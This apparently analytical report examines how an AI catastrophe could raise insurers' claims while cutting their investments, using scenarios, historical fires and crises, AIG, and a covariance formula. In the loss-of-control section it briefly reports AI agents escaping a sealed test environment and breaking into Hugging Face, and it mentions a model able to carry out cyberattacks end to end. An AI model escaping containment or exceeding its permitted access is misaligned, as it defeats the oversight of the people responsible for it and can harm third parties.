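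The researchers measured how much US life insurers' portfolios overlap using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two insurers own none of the same bonds and 1 if they own the same bonds in the same proportions. Two insurers would score 0.5 if each put half its money into a bond they both own and half into one bond that the other doesn't own. Most pairs of life insurers had little overlap, and it shrank slightly between 2016 and 2024. The weighted average for all pairs fell from 0.162 to 0.147 for public bonds, and from 0.062 to 0.056 for private placements.

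A second test identified pairs of insurers whose holdings overlapped more than chance would explain. For private placements, the share of such pairs rose from 19.1% to 21.2%. Asset managers seem to be part of the reason. Athene had more than 40 such links, because its parent Apollo arranges deals that many insurers join. MassMutual, the largest holder of private placements among life insurers, makes many of its own loans and had only five. Resolution Life's links rose from 51 to 66 after it partnered with the investment firm Blackstone.

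Meisenzahl and colleagues conclude that the move into private placements has made life insurers less interconnected overall, since the strongest overlaps are among smaller companies. This is good evidence that insurers don't all own the same things, but it is weaker evidence about their shared exposure to AI, because cosine similarity compares individual bonds. If one insurer has lent to a data center in Texas and another to a data center in Virginia, they score 0, even if the same technology company rents both. The data also stop at the end of 2024, before much of the recent borrowing for data centers.

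Casualty insurers, which would owe most of the claims, are less likely to sell assets in a panic, because they keep more cash and can often pay liability claims over several years. Cyber insurers might have to pay faster, because their customers need money to restore systems and replace lost income.

### Five kinds of event

How closely claims and investment losses are linked depends on the kind of event.

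| Event | Claims | Invested assets |
|---|---|---|
| Mass AI-enabled cyberattack | Large, mainly on cyber and business interruption policies | A broad fall in shares if the attack stops banks or payments, otherwise modest |
| Fault at a widely used model provider | Large, on cyber and liability policies | AI shares and debt hit directly |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Large for life and health insurers | A broad fall in shares, property and weaker companies' bonds |
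| Loss of control of an AI system | Anything from almost none to more than insurers could pay | Severe if governments halt AI development |
| Investment bust with no accident | Fewer, mainly on D&O and credit insurance | AI shares and debt hit hardest |

Officials seem most worried about a mass cyberattack. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators. He called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system, Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reported. Insurers would face something similar from many separate attacks if AI let each criminal gang make 100 a week instead of 10, a cyber analyst at the broker Marsh McLennan pointed out in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point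 of Failure Rethink*.

Insurers' investments might hold up quite well against many separate attacks, since each victim would be a small part of the market. AI companies might gain customers, as businesses bought AI tools to defend themselves. An attack that stopped payments for weeks would hurt those investments more, because almost every company would lose sales.

A fault at a large model provider is the most direct link between insurers' claims and their investments. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. If one of them released a version that quietly gave wrong answers, thousands of customers might claim on their own insurance or face lawsuits. The same fault would reduce the provider's revenue, which would hurt its shareholders and the lenders to the data centers it rents.

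According to CAS, analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter thought in 2025 that businesses did not yet depend on AI enough for one failure to hit them all, and said CyberCube agreed. By 2026 CyberCube was listing AI as a possible single point of failure, with a handful of models underlying thousands of organizations. Both views may have been right at the time.

Spreading customers across several AI providers would help less than it seems. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that related losses can spread even between customers of different providers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses the simpler case in which many AI agents share one model. In its theory, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below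 a certain floor, however many agents there are, because the same fault can affect them all. The theory explains why an insurer can't diversify this risk away, but the paper's numbers are only illustrative and don't measure how large the risk is.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would remove much of the separation between the two kinds of insurers, because life insurers would owe death benefits while their shares, mortgages and corporate bonds lost value. Annuities would offset some of the losses, because insurers stop paying them when the customer dies. Technology companies might do better than most if people stayed at home, as in 2020, though perhaps not if the public blamed AI for the disease.

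Loss of control means an AI system acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In a limited breach in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear which policies would pay after a larger incident. Cyber policies often distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and Laux and colleagues note that AI agents make the two harder to tell apart.

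The claims from such an incident could be much smaller than the investment losses. Suppose engineers stopped a dangerous system before it did much damage, and governments then banned similar ones. Insurers would have few claims to pay, but they would lose money on their shares in companies that could no longer sell their main product. At the other extreme, there would be no claims if loss of control led to human extinction, which some experts warn is possible.

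An investment bust could happen without an accident and would still produce some claims. Shareholders would sue directors for overstating what AI could earn, and banks would claim on credit insurance for data-center loans. A fall in share prices as large as the dotcom bust would reduce US households' wealth by 8%, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, and spending might then fall by 1.6% of GDP. That could cause a recession, in which more companies would default and more lenders would claim. But businesses would have no new reason to claim on their cyber policies.

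### When government bonds would help

In most crises, investors sell shares and buy government bonds because they trust governments to repay. This raises the price of the bonds and lowers their yield, the return a new buyer earns. Insurers that own these bonds make a gain that offsets part of their other losses.

Suppose an insurer with $100 million in assets holds $20 million in shares, $25 million in government bonds, $25 million in corporate bonds, and the rest in cash and other assets that keep their value. Its bonds gain 5% for each percentage point that yields fall and lose 5% for each point they rise. An AI catastrophe cuts share prices by 40% and raises the extra yield that investors demand on corporate bonds by two points.

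| Gain or loss ($m) | Government yields fall by 1 point | Government yields rise by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Government bonds | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Corporate bonds | −1.25 | −3.75 |
| Total | −8.0 | −13.0 |

If investors flee to government bonds, the insurer's gain on those bonds cancels its loss on corporate bonds. If government yields rise instead, the insurer loses on everything, and its total loss is more than 50% larger than in the first case.

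Bond yields could rise if the catastrophe also caused inflation. An attack that shut down ports or power grids would make goods scarce, and central banks might keep interest rates high to control prices. UMass Isenberg (2026), a business school, describes a related scenario in which war in the Middle East raises oil prices, the Federal Reserve keeps rates high, and AI shares fall because of those rates rather than disappointing earnings. This resembles 2022, when shares and bonds fell together. The Swiss Re Institute (2026), the reinsurer's research arm, forecasts US inflation of 3.3% for 2026, above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, which would make it harder to cut rates quickly in a crisis.

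Government bonds could also lose value if a bailout required so much borrowing that investors demanded higher yields, and an attack on payment systems could temporarily stop insurers from selling them.

Falling yields help casualty insurers more than life insurers. A life insurer that has promised income for 30 years needs more money today to fund that income when yields are low, so a rise in what it owes offsets some of its gain on bonds. US insurers' accounts don't show most of either change at first.

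### How large could the losses be?

Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014) designed the most relevant scenario, *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario*, at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies so that insurers could test themselves against claims and investment losses from the same event. In it, a malicious insider adds hidden code to database software that has about half the world market. For 15 months the code introduces small errors and corrupts the backups, and by the time anyone finds it, companies no longer know which of their records to trust. The scenario doesn't involve AI, but a widely used model that gave subtly wrong answers for a year would have much the same effects.

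To estimate the damage, the researchers scored each industry by how many of its companies used the software and how much they depended on it. They turned the scores into falls in productivity, confidence and consumption, fed these into a model of the world economy, and applied the results to an imaginary insurer's investments. The losses below are measured against a forecast without the attack.

| Version | Lost world output over five years | Largest fall in US shares | Long-term loss on the insurer's portfolio |
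|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.5 trillion | 27% | 3% |
| Shocks 1.5 times as large | $7.4 trillion | 35% | 3.5% |
| Shocks 1.75 times as large | $8.8 trillion | 39% | 4.5% |
| Same, but undetected for 24 months | $15 trillion | 52% | 8% |

By the same measure, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 cost $20 trillion. The team put the annual chance of an event this severe at roughly 1%, but based that on experts' judgement. The portfolio losses are rough too. The summary gives 4% instead of 3% for the standard version, and one chart's caption gives 15%.

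The portfolio loses so little because it is very cautious. Only 10% of it is in shares, and about 85% is in government and corporate bonds, most of them rated A or higher. It has no separate category for private credit. Government bonds also offset losses unusually well. In the most extreme version, US consumer prices end up a third lower than forecast and the ten-year US government bond yield is more than four percentage points lower. The portfolio earns more than forecast in the fifth year. A catastrophe that raised consumer prices would remove this offset. Ruffle and colleagues also assumed that corporate defaults would triple, a figure they called arbitrary.

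US casualty insurers are more exposed to the stock market. A 27% fall in their $560 billion of shares in outside companies would cost them about $150 billion, or 12% of their surplus. The most extreme version would cost them nearly $290 billion, and also paying the whole $100 billion of direct damage in Trout and colleagues' worst case would bring the total to about 31% of their surplus. The sector as a whole could pay that, but a few insurers with a large cyber business and many shares might not be able to.

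The claims figure in this calculation has to come from another source, because the Sybil scenario doesn't estimate claims in dollars. The team instead scored the change in claims for each type of insurance from −5 to 5. D&O, general liability, product recall and trade credit insurance all got 5, the largest increase, while life and health insurance got 0. The team expected insurance to cover less than 1% of the direct costs, since few companies had cyber policies in 2014. More companies have them now, so a similar event would bring more claims.

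The Cambridge centre later worked with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, on a scenario in which a major payment system is attacked. Lloyd's (2023) put the average loss of world output at $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It gave the mildest version a 3.3% chance within five years and the most extreme one 0.12%. For comparison, insurers collected just over $9 billion in cyber premiums in 2022. The published results do not include investment losses.

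Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* projects that the world economy would recover fully by the third year. It also says such an attack would be difficult because payment companies mostly write their own software, so a flaw in one system may not exist in another. AI may have weakened that defence since 2023. Trout and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, Mythos, that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system and carry out attacks from start to finish. Such a model might let an attacker break several different systems at once.

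Other estimates model a market fall without an AI accident. The Swiss Re Institute considered a lasting 20% fall in the S&P 500's valuation multiple, the price investors pay for each dollar of earnings. According to Gallin's *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand* (2026), this would erase at least $10 trillion of US household wealth and reduce demand by one to two percentage points or more. If the shares insurers hold fell by the same 20%, casualty insurers would lose about $112 billion, or 9% of their surplus. However, the institute considers a gradual and uneven repricing more likely than a sudden correction, according to its summary, *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026).

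A gradual fall in asset prices would be easier for insurers to survive, because they would have time to raise premiums and add to their surplus. The economy might also cope better than the size of the fall suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations examined a forecast in which US shares fall by 30% and found the longer-term effects rather benign under standard assumptions, but asked whether those assumptions leave out important changes in the economy.

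### How markets have reacted so far

Investors have plenty of warnings that AI shares may be overpriced. The IAIS's *2026 Mid-Year GIMAR Update* (2026) reported in July that shares in several major markets were still highly valued despite periodic falls. In October, the head of market strategy at a London investment bank warned that the AI boom could end in the S&P 500's worst fall since 2008 (Stamm and Jaisinghani, 2026, *AI Bubble Risks Worst S&P 500 Crash Since 2008, Strategist Says*). The same month, the International Monetary Fund cautioned against "complacency" in financial markets.

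Half of the respondents to the Federal Reserve's survey for its spring 2026 stability report named AI as a risk, up from 30% six months earlier. The survey had only about 20 respondents, so the rise amounts to roughly four people, and more respondents named geopolitical tension and an oil shock than AI. Their reasons for naming AI included high share prices and borrowing for data centers, which could threaten an insurer's assets, and cyberattacks, which could raise its claims.

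Regulators have also become more concerned about accidents. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to financial markets within six months.

The attack on Hugging Face gave investors a reason to reconsider AI companies, but it did not end the boom. More than two months later, *AI wealth boom leaves US households exposed to a $27 trillion wipeout* (Rosanes, 2026) still reported a record surge in wealth, and the warnings in October were about a crash that had not yet happened. AI shares may have dipped in the days after the attack, but a brief dip would matter little to an insurer that did not have to sell.

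Investors have reacted strongly to threats to AI companies' profits. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that was much cheaper to build than American ones. Nobody had been harmed, and cheaper AI was good for most businesses. Meta's credit risk reached a record in October 2026, which reflected worries about borrowing, not harm.

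An accident could still cause a fall like Nvidia's if investors expected it to reduce profits for years. Which companies' shares fell would suggest why investors were selling. If they were worried about one developer's liability, its shares should fall while its rivals' hold steady or rise. If they expected governments to restrict AI generally, or customers to stop using it, shares in chipmakers and data-center owners should fall too. An industry-wide fall would hurt insurers much more, because their AI investments are spread across the whole industry.

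## Have insurers' claims and assets been hit together before?

Insurers have faced claims and investment losses together several times since the 1830s. City fires burned both the buildings that local insurers covered and some of the property behind their investments. In 2008, falling house prices hurt AIG in two ways, because it had both guaranteed and bought mortgage debt. Most policyholders recovered more than half of what insurers owed them, but those in Chicago in 1871 recovered much less.

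| Event | Did one cause raise claims and cut assets? | Who failed | What claimants received |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York fire, 1835 | Possibly, but claims were the main problem | 23 of 26 local fire insurers | A share of what was left |
| Chicago fire, 1871 | Yes, for local insurers | 58 to 68 insurers, including all 14 local ones | About 40% overall |
| San Francisco earthquake and fire, 1906 | Yes, for local insurers | About 20 insurers | 80% to 90% overall |
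| September 11 attacks and the fall in shares, 2001–2003 | Only to a small extent | Very few insurers | Nearly all valid claims in full |
| AIG, 2008 | Yes | Nobody, because the US government rescued it | Full payment |
| Bond insurers, 2008 | Partly | Ambac and some rivals | Often less than full payment, or years of delay |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Yes, for a few months | Almost nobody | Valid claims in full, but many losses had no cover |

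### New York, 1835

In December 1835 a fire destroyed nearly 700 buildings in lower Manhattan, mostly shops, warehouses and other businesses. It caused $20 million in damage, according to *Damages*, a City University of New York history page, and 23 of the city's 26 fire insurers went bankrupt. The historian Baranoff explains that these insurers had sold mostly to local customers, partly because many states taxed out-of-state insurers to discourage competition.

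Claims alone could have ruined these companies. One of them, Eagle Fire, insured about $10 million of property. After it paid a dividend in July 1835, its fund for ordinary losses held less than $75,000, or 0.75% of that amount, according to the New York Court of Chancery's *Scott v. Eagle Fire Co* (1838). A calamity later that year, almost certainly the December fire, caused losses larger than all its funds, including its shareholders' capital.

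The fire's effect on the insurers' assets is less clear. The fire burned the city's financial district and closed the stock exchange for several days, so a company with local investments would have had trouble selling them. Any harm from this would have fallen on companies that were probably already insolvent.

The courts then had to decide who would bear the shortfall. In Eagle Fire's case, policyholders came ahead of shareholders. In *Lowene v. Am. Fire Ins* (1837), a policyholder of another insolvent insurer asked the New York Court of Chancery for priority because his loss had happened before the other claimants' losses. The court refused, so he had to share the remaining assets with them.

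### Chicago, 1871

The Chicago fire of October 1871 destroyed nearly 18,000 buildings and caused insured losses of $90 million to $100 million. Baranoff counts 68 bankruptcies among the roughly 200 fire insurers operating in the city, and estimates that policyholders recovered about 40% of what insurers owed them. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Insurance* entry gives 58 bankruptcies and reports that only about half of insured Chicagoans received payment. According to the trade magazine Rough Notes, another 83 companies paid part of what they owed and 31 paid in full.

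Most of the bankrupt companies came from other cities and presumably owned little in Chicago. They failed because their claims were too large. Chicago's own 14 insurers all failed too, and they were in a worse position because the fire could destroy their assets as well as the property they insured.

One of them was the Great Western Insurance Company, whose collapse Cordery (2025) describes in detail in *Gilded Age Entrepreneur*. Some of its directors had paid for their shares with mortgages on property that the fire then destroyed. Many shareholders had paid only a fifth of the price of their shares and still owed the rest. The company could in theory demand this money in an emergency, but most shareholders could not afford to pay, and some had just lost their homes.

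Fire insurance normally protects a mortgage lender too, but that protection failed in Chicago. If Great Western had a mortgage on a building insured by another local company and that company failed, Great Western had little security left except the land. An insurer could therefore lose money on its investments because another insurer hadn't paid its claims.

Ten days after the fire, Great Western announced that it would pay every claim in full. It said it had about $236,000 in cash and property, although it had reported more than $4 million of insured risks the previous December. It went bankrupt in February 1872. Some policyholders sold their claims to brokers for a small fraction of their value, and the receiver began suing shareholders for the money they still owed on their shares. Albert Pullman, whose brother George ran the Pullman railway-car company, owed about $8,000 and fought hard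 to avoid paying.

Great Western had hidden how little capital it had, and some of its customers thought it was a fraud. It is therefore a poor guide to how a well-run insurer would cope. But Cordery found that its finances differed little from those of other firms, and thinks the weakness might never have been discovered without the fire.

The fire also lowered the value of investments far from Chicago. The Nation's *A Chronicle of the Chicago Fire*, written within weeks of the disaster, reported that forced selling to cover losses had reduced securities prices by nearly 10% on average. Even government bonds fell, because financial companies sold whatever they could turn into cash fastest. Prices had already begun to recover, so the fall mattered most to companies that had to sell at once.

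Fireman's Fund, an insurer in San Francisco, had $529,365 of claims from Chicago. These used up all its capital, according to a 1930s profile in Time, but it survived by collecting more money from its shareholders. Great Western had tried the same thing and failed. Fireman's Fund probably succeeded because few of its shareholders had lost anything in Chicago.

A fire in Boston bankrupted another 32 insurers a year later. Baranoff estimates that policyholders there recovered about 70% of their insured losses, even though the industry had little time to rebuild its capital.

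### San Francisco, 1906

The April 1906 earthquake and the fires that followed caused about $350 million of damage in San Francisco, two thirds of it insured. About 20 insurers had to stop doing business, some temporarily. Baranoff estimates that insurers paid $225 million, or around 90% of what they owed. A committee of the city's Chamber of Commerce put the share closer to 80%, according to a newspaper report that December, *At Least Four Square Miles of Area Burned*.

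Either figure is about twice the recovery rate in Chicago. Baranoff gives much of the credit to agreements among insurers that had kept premiums high enough to pay for an occasional disaster. The losses were also spread more widely. Leonard, in *Insurance history snippet*, counts 243 insurers that paid claims and puts the bill for British companies at about $108 million, though The Times calculated $88 million. The earthquake did not damage the assets these companies held in Britain.

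This time the local company was Fireman's Fund, and it had the same problem as Chicago's insurers in 1871. It owed $11.2 million, $4.2 million more than its assets, according to Ets-Hokin (2017), in *Finding aid to the Fireman's Fund Insurance Company Records*. A San Francisco newspaper, quoted by Zinkewicz (2006) in *100 years after the quake*, wrote that the business had "suffered at both ends of the scale". Most of its securities were in San Francisco enterprises and had fallen badly in value because of the damage to the city.

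The company would have been insolvent even if its investments had kept their full value, since $7 million could cover only about 63% of its claims. The fall in the value of its securities widened the gap. The company offered policyholders half of what it owed them in cash and half in shares of a new company, which took over its business. The directors put in more money, and the other shareholders paid a levy of $300 each. Leonard thinks the shares turned out to be a good deal, but a family that needed to rebuild its house in 1906 could not have paid for the work with them.

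The California Insurance Company, another local insurer, paid all its claims in cash. Its net losses were $1.84 million. It raised nearly all of this from its shareholders in eight installments totaling $305 a share, and they paid 98% of what it asked for. This account comes from *The Spirit of 1906* (Brooks, 1921), a memoir by the company's secretary that the company published, so it is naturally flattering. Brooks also recalls a meeting at which many other insurers wanted to settle all claims at 75 cents on the dollar, whether or not they could afford more.

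### Did the San Francisco claims cause the panic of 1907?

Insurance claims can themselves depress markets if insurers have to move enough money to pay them. Odell and Weidenmier (2004) argue in *Real Shock, Monetary Aftershock* that this happened after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. British insurers paid their claims from funds at home, so large amounts of gold left London for the United States that autumn. To recover the gold, which it needed to back its currency, the Bank of England raised interest rates and discriminated against American finance bills, a form of short-term borrowing that US firms relied on. Credit became scarce in the US, the economy went into recession, and a banking panic followed in October 1907.

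*Was the Panic of 1907 a Global Crisis?* (Rodgers and Payne, 2015) cites Odell and Weidenmier's estimate that $115 million of gold left London, and reports that the Bank of England raised its rate by 2.5 percentage points between September and November. The earthquake damage equaled 1.3% to 1.8% of US national income. A disaster of the same relative size today would cost more than $400 billion.

Rodgers and Payne identify the rise and fall of copper prices as another cause of the panic. Copper rose from about £87 a ton to £116 in the six months after the insurance money arrived, then fell to £60 over the following year. Banks that had lent to copper businesses failed in five countries, including Japan, Italy and Chile. The insurance payments may have contributed to the copper boom, because San Francisco needed wire to rebuild, but world demand for electrical equipment was growing anyway.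 The earthquake was therefore probably one of several causes of the panic.

The Dow Jones index lost nearly 11% in the two weeks after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, according to Elfenbein's *The Great Quake* (2006), although other news could explain some of the fall. The larger crashes of 1907 came after most insurers had paid, so they did not affect most claimants.

Central banks no longer have to defend a stock of gold, so the same chain of events is less likely today. After a catastrophe they would probably cut interest rates, unless inflation was too high. But insurers could still have to sell investments in one country to pay large claims in another.

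### September 11 and the fall in shares

The September 11 attacks cost insurers between $30 billion and $40 billion at 2001 prices. They led to simultaneous claims on property, aviation, life, business interruption and workers' compensation policies. Lloyd's alone paid $4.7 billion, according to its *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry* (2020). Insurers also lost a great deal of money on shares over the same period.

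The attacks caused only a small part of the fall in share prices. By the day before the attacks, the S&P 500 had already fallen 28% from its March 2000 peak. It lost another 12% in the week after the exchanges reopened, but recovered that loss within a month. It then fell again, to a low of about half its peak in October 2002. The end of the dotcom boom, a recession and accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom explain most of the decline.

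US property and casualty insurers had about $317 billion of surplus at the end of 2000, $290 billion a year later and $285 billion at the end of 2002. The total decline, about 10%, was smaller than the claims from the September 11 attacks alone. Reinsurers outside the US paid a large part of those claims, and premiums and new capital offset some of the losses, so the fall in surplus can't be divided neatly into claims and investment losses.

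Investment losses more clearly outweighed claims at Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers. Its equity fell from about €24 billion at the end of 2000 to €14 billion two years later. The September 11 attacks cost it between €2 billion and €3 billion, roughly a quarter of the decline. Falling share prices caused most of the rest, and the company had unusually large stakes in other German financial firms. It survived, but it lost its top credit rating and had to raise nearly €4 billion from shareholders in 2003.

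Very few insurers failed, and most of those that did failed because of either claims or investment losses, not both. Japan's Taisei Fire and Marine collapsed in November 2001 because a reinsurance pool had exposed it to claims from the September 11 attacks. The German life insurer Mannheimer failed in 2003 because of its investments in shares, and an industry rescue company took over its policies.

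Policyholders received nearly all of what insurers owed them. The biggest dispute, over the World Trade Center, was about whether the two planes counted as one event or two, not whether the insurers could pay. Within months of the attacks, investors put billions of dollars into new insurers in Bermuda, even though share prices were falling, because they expected high premiums after such a large loss.

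### AIG in 2008

In 2008 the collapse in US house prices hit both claims and assets. AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, was exposed to mortgages in two parts of the group. Its AIG Financial Products unit had guaranteed nearly $80 billion of complex securities, many backed by mortgages to borrowers with poor credit. AIG's US life insurers had bought mortgage securities with other people's cash.

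The guarantees were credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a debt goes bad. AIG's swaps became expensive long before most of the guaranteed debt defaulted, because many of them required AIG to hand over collateral when the debt fell in price. For example, if AIG had guaranteed $100 million of mortgage securities and their price fell to $60 million, it might have had to send the buyer $40 million in cash, even with every interest payment arriving on time.

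A fall in house prices therefore weakened AIG repeatedly. Mortgage securities lost value, so AIG had to provide more collateral and report losses on the swaps. Those losses reduced its capital, and the rating agencies responded by cutting its credit rating, which entitled the buyers to still more collateral. AIG became less able to pay the banks as their protection rose in value on paper.

The life insurers' trouble came from securities lending. They lent bonds to banks and brokers, who gave them cash as security and could get it back by returning the bonds. This is fairly safe if the insurer keeps the cash where it is quickly available, but AIG's insurers put most of it into mortgage securities. By June 2008 they owed the borrowers about $75 billion, while the investments they had bought with the cash were worth about $60 billion.

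On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and the main rating agencies downgraded AIG. AIG could not meet the new collateral demands while the securities borrowers were also asking for their cash back. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in exchange for a stake of nearly 80%. AIG reported a loss of $99 billion for the year.

The rescue, which eventually involved commitments of about $182 billion, broke the cycle by removing the mortgage securities from AIG. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up one company to buy the life insurers' mortgage securities for about $20 billion and another to buy the debt that AIG had guaranteed. The second purchase was controversial because the banks lost nothing on debt with a face value of $62 billion. They received about $27 billion for it and kept the $35 billion of collateral that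 AIG had already given them.

AIG's ordinary policyholders also received full payment. They would have had some protection even without the rescue, because regulators had kept most of the insurance companies' assets separate from the swaps. But the life insurers lost more than $20 billion on their own securities lending. Some would probably have become insolvent without new capital from AIG, which by then could provide it only with the government's help.

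Asset prices recovered too late to help AIG, which had to pay within days, but the government could wait several years. Both companies that bought the mortgage securities had repaid the Federal Reserve in full by 2012, and the government gained almost $23 billion overall on the rescue. This gain does not mean that AIG was only short of cash, because many of the securities suffered real losses and the government had bought them at very low prices.

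### The bond insurers

Ambac and MBIA built their businesses on guaranteeing the bonds of US cities and states, which rarely default. A city paid a premium and could borrow more cheaply, because investors trusted the insurer's AAA rating, the highest there is. Both companies later guaranteed mortgage securities too. By 2007, each guaranteed more than $500 billion of debt and had less than $20 billion to pay claims.

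Suppose an insurer with $15 billion available has guaranteed $60 billion of mortgage debt. If 10% of that debt is lost, the insurer owes $6 billion and can pay in full. If 40% is lost, it owes $24 billion and can pay only 62.5 cents on the dollar. Spreading its guarantees over hundreds of securities would help little, because they all depend on house prices.

Ambac and MBIA owned mostly high-grade bonds, so their investments were a smaller problem than AIG's, but their guarantees were enough to ruin them. The claims they expected to pay rose as mortgage losses grew, and in 2008 the rating agencies took away their AAA ratings. Few borrowers would pay for a guarantee from a downgraded insurer, so the companies lost most of their new business. The bonds they had already guaranteed also fell in price, including those of cities with sound finances. Banks that had bought guarantees on mortgage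 debt had to record losses because the guarantor might not pay.

AIG nearly collapsed in a week, but the bond insurers had more time because most of their guarantees required no collateral. They usually had to cover only missed interest and principal, as each payment came due. Many banks also agreed to cancel their guarantees for much less than the losses they expected, which helped the insurers survive longer but left the banks to bear the rest.

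In 2010 Ambac's regulator ordered it to stop paying claims on its worst policies, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy later that year. Ambac paid those policyholders 25 cents in cash per dollar of claims from 2012 and 45 cents from 2014, and deferred the rest. MBIA avoided bankruptcy. In 2009 it moved its guarantees of city and state debt into a separate company with $5 billion of capital, and banks sued because this left less money to back its mortgage guarantees. Some mortgage insurers, which cover lenders against homeowners' defaults, also paid only part of their claims.

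### The pandemic forecast and what happened

The 2020 pandemic came closest to the double loss that people fear from AI, because it quickly affected almost every country, many types of insurance and most financial markets. In May 2020 Lloyd's forecast that the world's non-life insurers would pay about $107 billion in claims that year, matching the worst hurricane years, and lose another $96 billion on their investments, for a total of $203 billion.

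The forecast was reasonable at the time. US shares had fallen by 34% in five weeks, and property and casualty insurers' surplus had dropped by about $75 billion in the first quarter. But by the end of the year, shares were 16% higher than at its start, and the same insurers had a record surplus of more than $900 billion. Insurers reported roughly $40 billion in claims worldwide over the next two years, well under half of the forecast.

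Lloyd's own market also did better than its forecast for the industry suggested. In the first half of 2020, its investments returned 1.2% and its net resources, the equivalent of surplus, rose (Lloyd's, 2020). Investments returned 2.9% over the full year (Lloyd's, 2021), compared with 4.8% in 2019. Net resources rose from £30.6 billion to £33.9 billion.

Lloyd's still lost £0.9 billion before tax. Its members expected to pay £6.2 billion of pandemic claims, or £3.4 billion after reinsurance. The market's resources grew despite the loss only because about £4 billion came from elsewhere, such as new capital from its members. They were willing to provide it partly because premiums on renewed policies were rising by an average of 10.8%.

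The investment losses did not last, mainly because central banks intervened. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, bought government bonds on a huge scale and promised its first purchases of corporate bonds. Falling rates raised the price of bonds that insurers already owned, and the promise calmed the corporate bond market before the Federal Reserve had bought much. Governments also gave money to businesses and households, which prevented many defaults. Technology companies led the recovery in shares.

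Policy terms kept claims from the COVID-19 pandemic down. Most business interruption policies covered lost income only after physical damage to a property, and many US policies explicitly excluded viruses, a change insurers made after the 2003 SARS outbreak. US courts mostly ruled for the insurers, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in January 2021 that many policies with different wording covered closures caused by the pandemic.

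Insurers remained able to pay valid claims partly because they had not promised to cover most of the losses, so a restaurant that closed for months could receive nothing. If insurers exclude AI in the same way, they will be safer from an AI catastrophe, but their customers will have less protection.

### What made a double loss fatal

Insurers that owned assets in the same place as their customers were the most exposed. Great Western's mortgages and Fireman's Fund's securities lost value in the same fires that produced their claims, while British insurers could pay San Francisco claims from investments that the earthquake had not affected. Today an insurer can own assets all over the world and still repeat the local companies' mistake if most of those assets depend on the same few technology companies. But concentrated investments seldom ruined an insurer by themselves. Most of the companies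 that failed in the city fires had sold so much insurance that they could not have paid their claims even if their assets had kept their full value.

Guaranteeing the same assets was more dangerous than only owning them. Many life insurers owned mortgage securities in 2008 and survived the crisis, though with losses. AIG had also guaranteed such securities for others, and it didn't have enough cash to support those guarantees. Insurers that guarantee data-center loans today usually have to pay only after a borrower defaults, so they are more likely to decline slowly, as bond insurers did, than to face a sudden crisis like AIG's.

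Borrowed money made losses harder to survive, because lenders could demand it back at the worst time. AIG's life insurers took in cash by lending out securities, and their counterparties could demand that cash back within weeks, but the mortgage securities the insurers bought with it would take years to repay. A liability policyholder cannot demand money back in this way, because the insurer owes nothing until there is a claim.

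The worked example at the start, in which $8 billion of AI claims and a 25% fall in assets left an insurer $3 billion short, shows how much time can matter. Suppose the insurer has to sell assets at the low price to pay the $8 billion immediately, and the market then recovers fully. It would have about $19.3 billion of assets and $17.5 billion of ordinary liabilities, so it could pay everyone in full and have $1.8 billion left over. If it could pay the claims after the recovery instead, it would have $4.5 billion left over.

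An insurer whose debts exceed its assets after a market fall can survive until prices recover only if its regulator and creditors let it keep operating. In 2020 the market recovered within months, before most insurers needed that permission. AIG needed a government loan to survive until the market recovered. Great Western had no time to wait, and waiting would not have helped because the houses behind its mortgages had burned down.

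## How much does the correlation take off the value of a policy?

If AI catastrophes often brought market crashes, an AI policy from the example insurer would be worth about 6.5% less than if the two were unrelated. The reduction would be about twice as large if AI claims exactly used up the insurer's surplus, and zero if the claims were small. These averages understate the harm an unpaid claim would do to a business already weakened by an AI catastrophe.

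### How to calculate the expected unpaid claim

Suppose a business has a policy that would pay $10 million after an AI catastrophe. If the insurer stays solvent, it pays the claim in full. If the insurer fails and pays 88 cents on the dollar, the business loses 12% of its claim, or about $1.2 million.

To value the policy in advance, the business can multiply the claim by the unpaid share in each possible outcome and average the results, weighted by probability. This average is the expected unpaid claim, E[C × U], where C is the claim, U is the unpaid share and E denotes the weighted average.

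It is tempting to multiply the average claim by the average unpaid share, but this works only if the two are unrelated. The general formula has an extra term:

E[C × U] = E[C] × E[U] + Cov(C, U)

Cov(C, U) is the covariance of C and U, the average of (C − E[C]) × (U − E[U]). Expanding this product and averaging gives E[C × U] − E[C] × E[U], which is why the formula holds. The covariance measures the wrong-way part of the loss. It is positive if the unpaid share U tends to be high when the claim C is high, and negative if the insurer usually fails when it owes the business little.

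### A 1% catastrophe and a 5% crash

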